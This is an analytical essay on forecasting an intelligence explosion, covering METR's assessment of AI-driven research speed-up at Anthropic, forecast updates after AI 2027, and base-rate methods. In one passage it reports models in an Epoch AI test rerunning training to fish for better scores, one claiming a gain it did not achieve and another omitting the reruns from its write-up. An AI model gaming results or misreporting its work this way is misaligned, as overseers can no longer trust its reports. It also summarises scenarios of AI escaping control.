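The most direct evidence on feedback so far is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

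On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

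METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the work. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

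The finding bears on whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI researchers from speeding up progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. If training compute, the other source of capability, grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about 10 times, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

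If this is roughly right, it counts against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 for the elasticity between labour and computing power, since extra research labour would achieve almost nothing with an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the pace could double once and then hold steady, while an explosion requires it to keep rising. Cotra thinks the pace could keep rising, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic withheld.

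### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the process, but humans remained involved. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

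This is evidence against the claim that automating programming is enough to accelerate progress. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI also chose the research questions and interpreted the results, because people still had a large part in that work at Google DeepMind. The company assessed itself with its own index, so the steady rate isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9. Both findings could be correct if Anthropic had stronger internal models or used them more heavily. They could also differ because one index measures gains that the other misses.

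Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that he meant AI helping people design models, generate training data and find faults. The company had released three more models since the October report, so its position may really have changed. But AI can contribute a lot to a product without speeding up progress beyond its earlier trend, and the interview included no measurement that would show whether progress had sped up in this way.

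### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI can do research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested this assumption by asking AI models to match a discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

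On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% at equal running time, because its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol left the repetitions out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original, so models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

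Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the results as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The team explains in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, so good scores do not show that an agent can handle the rest of research.

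Both tests are small. Owen and Bye used one discovery and compared the models with a human method that had already succeeded, though many human attempts to find a new training method presumably fail. The reviewers in the other study knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

The failures matter more for the date of a possible intelligence explosion than for whether one would follow full automation. Someone who expects explosive growth in 2029 and someone who expects it never to happen could both have predicted that the models of mid-2026 would fail, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1. The failures are much stronger evidence against the forecast that research would be fully automated by the summer of 2026. The misleading write-ups also bear on speed, because people would have to check each result for as long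 as they overstate the findings.

These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. In the strict version of Benjamin Jones's model, research is ten times as fast when people still do a tenth of the tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

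### AI 2027 and its dated predictions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and numbers. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, automate programming early in 2027, and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

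Not everyone on the *AI 2027* team expected events to move this fast. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and that other members had later medians. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

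In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the first part of the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and further data had raised this estimate to about 75% by July. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI personal assistants would arrive but few people would use them.

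| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the scorer combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, had put reality only about a month behind the scenario and noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

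Another complication is that the scenario's originally published curve for AI's time horizon contained an error. The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model. The same data therefore put the scenario either a third behind or on schedule.

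The prediction most relevant to an intelligence explosion was the least accurate. By early 2026, AI had sped up the companies' research far less than the scenario required. A critic calculated from the forecasters' own estimates that the speed-up was 17% of the predicted amount. The forecasters said the main reason for the gap was that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

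### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would be able to replace human programmers. In 2025, the writer titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly of how it treated the time horizon. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.65, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

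On such a curve, the starting point has little effect on the forecast. Ten doublings take about 29 months and twenty take about 40, so if present-day AI were a thousand times less capable, or ten doublings further back, the forecast would move by less than a year. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would delay it by almost four years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink. titotal argued that the forecasters had given weak reasons for this assumption and had not properly checked whether the curve fitted past data. titotal also pointed out that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show a curve from their model.

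Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and promised to change the write-up, but he and titotal still disagreed about method. In titotal's view, people should not base important decisions on a model with so little validation. Lifland and his colleagues argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that doing nothing means betting on slow progress.

They have since replaced the model and conceded more of the argument. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would mean programming is fully automated, and people strongly disagree about how far the doublings will speed up, which can change the forecast enormously. The update therefore adds methods that extrapolate from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

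### Three months from August to November

The same August update reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The forecasters had already changed their dates several times. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of programming in about 2029, later than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April his median had moved to mid-2028 because programming agents had improved faster than expected.

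METR's assessment led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a similar figure, about 0.7.) This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February it had been the quantity furthest behind. All of them now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", the stage at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That would go well beyond AGI but fall short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

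The assessment is more direct evidence against the authors' own model than for any date. Under even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. A model that put the chance at 20% would be favoured by a likelihood ratio of at least 5 to 1. Other informed people had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised himself, but his recollection is weaker evidence than a probability published beforehand.

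One of the new forecasts still comes from the old model, which had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. The forecast therefore relies on rare simulations in the tail of the model's results. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecasts were slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of them use the same recent acceleration or Anthropic's own figures on automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say they have not yet established why their model was wrong.

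### Does the first half support the second?

Events have now tested much of the first half of *AI 2027*, which covers agents, programming tests, revenue, computing power and the first effects of AI on research. They have not tested the second half, which runs from the full automation of programming to superintelligence and its political consequences. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that his 2021 scenario mostly extended ordinary trends, whereas *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then has to predict an intelligence explosion, which involves many more unknowns.

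Success on the first half should raise confidence in the second only a little, because people who don't expect an explosion could have made most of the same predictions. In a survey about AI in 2025, for example, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this test. The survey's forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half. A forecaster could do well on all these questions by understanding the industry, without knowing whether AI research will accelerate itself.

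Forecasters' understanding of the industry is some reason to trust the second half of their forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters have unusually good judgement about AI, and gives the second half a 30% chance of being right if they do and 15% if they don't. The overall chance that the second half is right is then 22.5%. If the record on the first half raises the reader's confidence in their judgement to 70%, that chance rises to only 25.5%.

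The effect of AI on research speed is an exception, because the second half of the scenario depends on it directly. A lasting and growing speed-up would support the scenario's mechanism in a way that accurate revenue predictions cannot. METR's figure of about a twofold speed-up is the first strong sign of this, but it covers one company over one year. For the scenario to hold, the speed-up must become many times larger, even though experiments and coordination could start to limit it.

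### Late and private evidence

The observations that would best distinguish strong from weak feedback may come too late to help anyone prepare. METR published its assessment in November 2026, more than a year after the acceleration it measured had begun. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a second assessment with the same delay might come out only afterwards. Better measurement tools might shorten the delay, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's own benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum and have little room to show further gains.

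A company may also know about an acceleration long before the public does. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

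The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

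Outsiders can't calculate a likelihood ratio from data they haven't seen. They can only estimate how likely METR would have been to reach its conclusion if the acceleration were real, and how likely if it weren't. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

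## Can past events serve as comparison cases?

The most useful evidence about what follows AGI may arrive late, so many forecasters start from how similar events went in the past. Psychologists call this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* explains that an inside view of AGI means mapping out the steps to it and estimating how long they will take. The formal models of AI research are inside views too, since they start from the causes of progress.

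### Where the outside view works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a team writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known how the other teams had fared when he gave his own optimistic estimate, but hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

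Kahneman told the story in a 1993 essay with the business strategy scholar Dan Lovallo. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quotes their conclusion that, when both views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". A year later the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students how long they would take to finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. A forecaster who knew only how long earlier theses had taken could have done better.

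There are thousands of earlier theses, and they resemble a new one about as closely as they resemble each other. Without similar past cases, the inside view can be the better guide. The professional forecaster de Neufville points out that someone who sees a car coming can predict whether it will hit him without knowing how often cars hit people. He adds that this kind of reasoning becomes unreliable a few steps ahead, because the possible outcomes multiply. He thinks even a loose comparison is better than none when an event has no clear precedent.

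### Every event belongs to many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman is to reach 80. She is Norwegian, smokes and runs marathons. Norwegians, smokers and marathon runners survive to 80 at different rates, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is a set of past cases that supplies a starting probability for a new one.

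Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the reference class problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who regards probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then the theory is no guide to what to believe.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended basing a forecast on the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer members, and a full description of any case fits only that case. The narrowest class for AGI would be earlier arrivals of AGI, and there have been none.

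Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they have many customers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. Someone forecasting what follows AGI has only one case to predict.

### Laplace's rule

One simple rule gives a probability even to an event that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The same assumptions apply to a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

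1 / (n + 2).

The result is the same as if the observer had begun with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Anyone who thinks AGI has not yet arrived can therefore count 70 years of failure, which gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

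so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows why this figure is too high for someone who knows only the record of failure. In 1956, before any failures, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, though few ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

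### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose the starting probability. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v).

The number v controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets it to 1. Laplace's rule is the case where v = 1 and N = 2. With v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (N − 1 + n + m). After 70 years of failure, the formula gives these chances of AGI within the next ten years.

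| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Davidson uses four reference classes to estimate the first-year chance of AGI, and prefers about 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The 11 successes he lists have a median completion time of 75 years, but he lowers the estimate because the list leaves out failures. If two technologies have transformed work and society, that class suggests an annual chance below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but solving one is not much like building AGI. The last class, other transformative technologies that scientists are now trying to build, sets a ceiling of about 1/100,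 because a higher figure would imply far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects.

If the starting chance is low, the long failure to build AGI lowers it only slightly. Seventy failures reduce a chance of 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the coming decades must therefore have a reason other than these failures.

The choice of trial can matter as much as the starting chance. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when each trial was a calendar year. It was 8% when the trials were fixed percentage increases in the total research done, and 15% when they were increases in the computing power that developers use for AI. Computing power was growing fast, so many trials would fit into those 15 years. His overall estimate was 8%, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. (He defined AGI as software that does virtually any mental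 task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is stricter than Genewein and colleagues' median human.)

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that the trials are only a way to produce a reasonable spread of dates, and that his inputs affect the result more than the use of trials does. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the work, was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median date than to estimate the chance of an early arrival.

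The method leaves out all evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. Given the same research effort, it would produce the same answer in 2026 whether the best AI was GPT-6 Astra or a far weaker system. Davidson intended this, and he offers the answer as a starting point for people to adjust. The forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely on the evidence he excludes.

### After AGI there are no trials

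AI researchers have been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success, so someone forecasting when it will arrive can count those years as failures. The same years can't be counted as failures of AGI to lead to superintelligence, because there was no AGI yet.

With n = 0, Davidson's formula gives 1/N, which is the number the user put in. Laplace's rule gives one half for any event with no record. If a forecaster treats the first, second and third years after AGI as separate questions, the rule gives a 50% chance that superintelligence first appears in each. These chances add up to 150%, but superintelligence can first appear in at most one of those years, so the total can't exceed 100%.

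The rule would become useful after AGI arrived, because each year without superintelligence would then count as a failure. Until then, the forecaster must take the starting probability from other kinds of event, and the forecast depends entirely on which kinds they choose.

### Reference classes for catastrophe

Freitas-Groff collected classes for two possible results of superhuman AGI: human extinction, and AI control of the resources that people would otherwise use. For each class he averaged several figures, giving less weight to those he considered weak. These are his results for a fifty-year period.

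| Comparison | Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Other species driven extinct | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| More capable species | Resources taken over | 6.0% | near 0 to 50% |
| Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and similar threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Governments and corporations | Resources controlled | 20% | 4.7% to 50% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
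| Major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 13.7% | 1.3% to 17.8% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | near 0 to 58.5% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates for AI control of resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. Such control need not be a disaster, since AI could use the resources in ways that benefit people. He calls the work rough and recommends adjusting the numbers. Some of them are certainly wrong, since his average for AI's future share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest figure in its range, 34.3%.

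The average for extinctions caused by more capable species is over 1,000 times the average for asteroids and similar threats, and more data on mammals or asteroids would barely narrow this gap. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous because it would be more intelligent than people has a reason to choose the species class, in which intelligence made the difference, while someone who sees AGI as one more thing that people have feared will choose the class of asteroids and similar threats. Freitas-Groff points out that an AI with goals is probably more dangerous than an accident of nature, but that the case for AGI risk is more speculative than the case for asteroids.

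The estimated chance that the next threatening invention will cause human extinction depends on how one counts past inventions. None has caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary case of extinction and half an imaginary case without it. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance for the next is 0.5 / (n + 1). Grouping inventions into seven broad categories, with all nuclear weapons in one, gives 0.5/8, or about 6%. Counting eighty separate inventions gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

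### Disasters that leave no observers

Every surviving civilisation will find that none of its past inventions killed everyone, however dangerous they were, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions an observer needs to exist limit what that observer can find.

Suppose that a civilisation has made seven threatening inventions, and that either all of them had a 1% chance of killing everyone or all of them had a 50% chance. The chance of surviving all seven is 93% in the safer case and 0.8% in the more dangerous one. If survival is ordinary evidence, it favours the safer case by about 120 to 1. Some philosophers object that survivors could not have observed anything else. On their view the likelihood ratio is 1, so survival is no evidence for the safer case.

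The effect doesn't distort classes of disasters that happened to others. People can count the species they have wiped out, for example. But Freitas-Groff lists the effect as a reason for caution about asteroids and other natural threats, because people can only live on a planet that has escaped such disasters.

### Growth modes and long-run output

Economic history provides a reference class for the speed of change after AGI. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the data well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and its growth rate was about a hundred times higher in each new period than in the one before.

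Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, describes an industrial economy that has doubled every 15 years for about a century. Eight doublings multiply output by 256 and take 120 years, so the industrial period should end fairly soon if it resembles the earlier ones. If growth then became a hundred times faster, the doubling time would fall to about eight weeks. Hanson reached this result without assuming anything about AI, although AI is an obvious candidate for the cause of such a speedup.

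The sample consists of two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. They do little to narrow down the forecast, as the spread in Hanson's own figures shows. The abstract of his paper gives a doubling time "measured in days", another version gives weeks, and the mailing-list message gives one month to four years. He also said, in a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, that the forecast holds only if the next transition resembles the earlier ones.

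David Roodman fitted a different shape to much of the same history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks, and output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and didn't expect output to actually become infinite. Hanson's curve allows growth to stay level until the next jump, while Roodman's implies continual acceleration, apart from the shocks. World growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, which counts somewhat against Roodman's model.

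The early population data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated or slowed. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, population grew by 0.039% a year in the first period and 0.054% in the second, so growth accelerated. But historians' estimate for the year 1 could easily be off by 100 million. If the true figure was 300 million, the rates become 0.043% and 0.027%, and growth slowed.

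In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter, apparently Roodman, accepted that the data are so bad that complex mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument. He still saw a use for a full statistical model, because it specifies how large the deviations from its curve should be, so the data can contradict it. Without that specification, someone can draw a curve of any shape and attribute every deviation to error.

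AI Impacts, a research group, used the same kind of data to test whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts applied that four-to-one ratio to earlier periods and found two doublings that appeared to break the pattern, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of output in that millennium are even less reliable than those for the Roman period, so this apparent precedent for a fast takeoff may be an error in the data.

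### Analogies for separate risks

A forecaster can also divide the post-AGI trajectory into smaller questions and find a reference class for each. De Neufville argues for doing this with nuclear war, which would differ from conventional war in its effects but might escalate in much the same way. Freitas-Groff lists several studies that used base rates to estimate the chance of individual dangers, including nuclear war between the United States and Russia and human extinction caused by bioweapons.

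How quickly firms will adopt AI is one of the better questions to study by comparison with past events. Electricity, computers and the internet all took time to spread through the economy, and many causes of the delay, such as retraining staff and replacing equipment, would also apply to AI. These technologies are a poor guide to whether AI will eventually do all mental work, because none of them could have done so.

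Questions about control have weaker analogies. The people whom rulers and slaveholders controlled for centuries were no more intelligent than their controllers and wanted mostly the same things as other people, so this history is less reassuring than some people find it. Other human species might be a closer comparison, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land, but the causes of their extinction are uncertain. Our ancestors may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals, though climate and interbreeding are rival explanations, and the cause is even less clear for most of the other species.

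Dividing the question can also lead to errors when the parts are not independent. Someone who estimates a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 20% chance of war over AI cannot simply multiply them to get the chance of both, because a very fast transition would make both more likely.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on choosing a class

In 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson compared AI with earlier accelerations in economic growth. Britain led the industrial revolution, but other countries copied Britain and traded with it, and no small group ended up with everything. He therefore expected the gains from AI to spread across many firms and countries.

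Yudkowsky thought the origin of human intelligence was the better comparison. Human brains are not very different from those of other apes, but humans changed the planet in a tiny fraction of the time evolution normally takes. An observer who judged the first humans by the record of earlier species would have expected nothing unusual.

Hanson replied that people forecasting a distant future should rely on concepts already tested on many ordinary cases, such as the concepts economists use to study innovation. Yudkowsky answered that the outside view has worked for questions like how long Christmas shopping will take, where a forecaster has a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. For something as new as AGI, he recommended drawing loose conclusions from visible causes, with wide margins of error. He thought two people who disagree about AI could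 keep answering each other with new reference classes indefinitely, which he and others call reference class tennis.

His standard is useful for judging the growth modes. Farming and industry differ so much from each other that an AI economy might not differ more from either of them. But they are only two cases, and even a dozen would be a small sample.

Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a list of them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That is a good reason to list the classes but a weaker reason to average them, because they are not a random sample, and adding five more kinds of consumer product would change the average without adding any information about AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probabilities of AI catastrophe altogether, go further and argue that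 no suitable class exists.

### "AI is different"

People who expect a dramatic post-AGI trajectory often answer historical comparisons by saying that AI is different. They argue that AI could escape control even though slaveholders kept control, because AI would be cleverer than its controllers, and that a superintelligence would find ways around the bottlenecks that past technologies ran into. Critics object that this answer can be used to dismiss any base rate, because nobody has observed a superintelligence and people can credit it with whatever ability their argument needs.

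They add that such claims have a poor record. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth would falter as coal became more expensive, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Both gave detailed reasons why the old trend could not continue, but extending the trend in world output would have produced a better forecast.

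Yudkowsky's side has its own list: nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing. None had a precedent, and people who reasoned from physics or engineering foresaw them better than people who said that such things had never happened. People remembered the cases on both lists because they suited the argument. A fair test would need a full set of claims that "this time is different", written down before anyone knew the outcome. Even then, people would still disagree about whether AGI belongs in the same reference class as the famine Ehrlich predicted or the atomic bomb.

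A claim that AI is different gives a reason to set the base rate aside if it identifies a feature on which the old pattern depended and explains why AI lacks that feature. For example, earlier inventions helped people do research but could not take over the work, so their history doesn't show what happens when an invention can improve itself. That difference can be partly measured, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. The claim that a superintelligence would overcome any obstacle identifies no such feature. A difference can also make the old base rate useless without showing whether it was too high or too low, since if AI is unlike every earlier technology, it is also unlike the ones that spread quickly.

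## How have other first-time events been predicted from theory?

Physicists and engineers have sometimes had to assess the risk of an event that had never happened. Before the first nuclear explosion, physicists had to decide whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In the 1970s, engineers estimated how often commercial reactors would melt down, although none of the type they studied had done so. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) began operating, physicists considered whether it could destroy the Earth. All of them relied on theory because they had no past cases to study, but some had much better reasons for confidence than others.

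### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, studied the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The first test went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the report.

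A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart and heat the nuclei around them, which pass some of the energy on to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". If this ratio is above 1, the fire dies out.

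Experiments at the University of Notre Dame during the war had supported the estimates of energy loss, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In their most pessimistic calculation, the three men therefore assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that each fusion would release the largest plausible amount of energy. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the lowest safety factor, about 1.6 at slightly over 100 billion degrees. But a bomb heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, and a ball of air 57 metres in radius would have had to reach the higher temperature.

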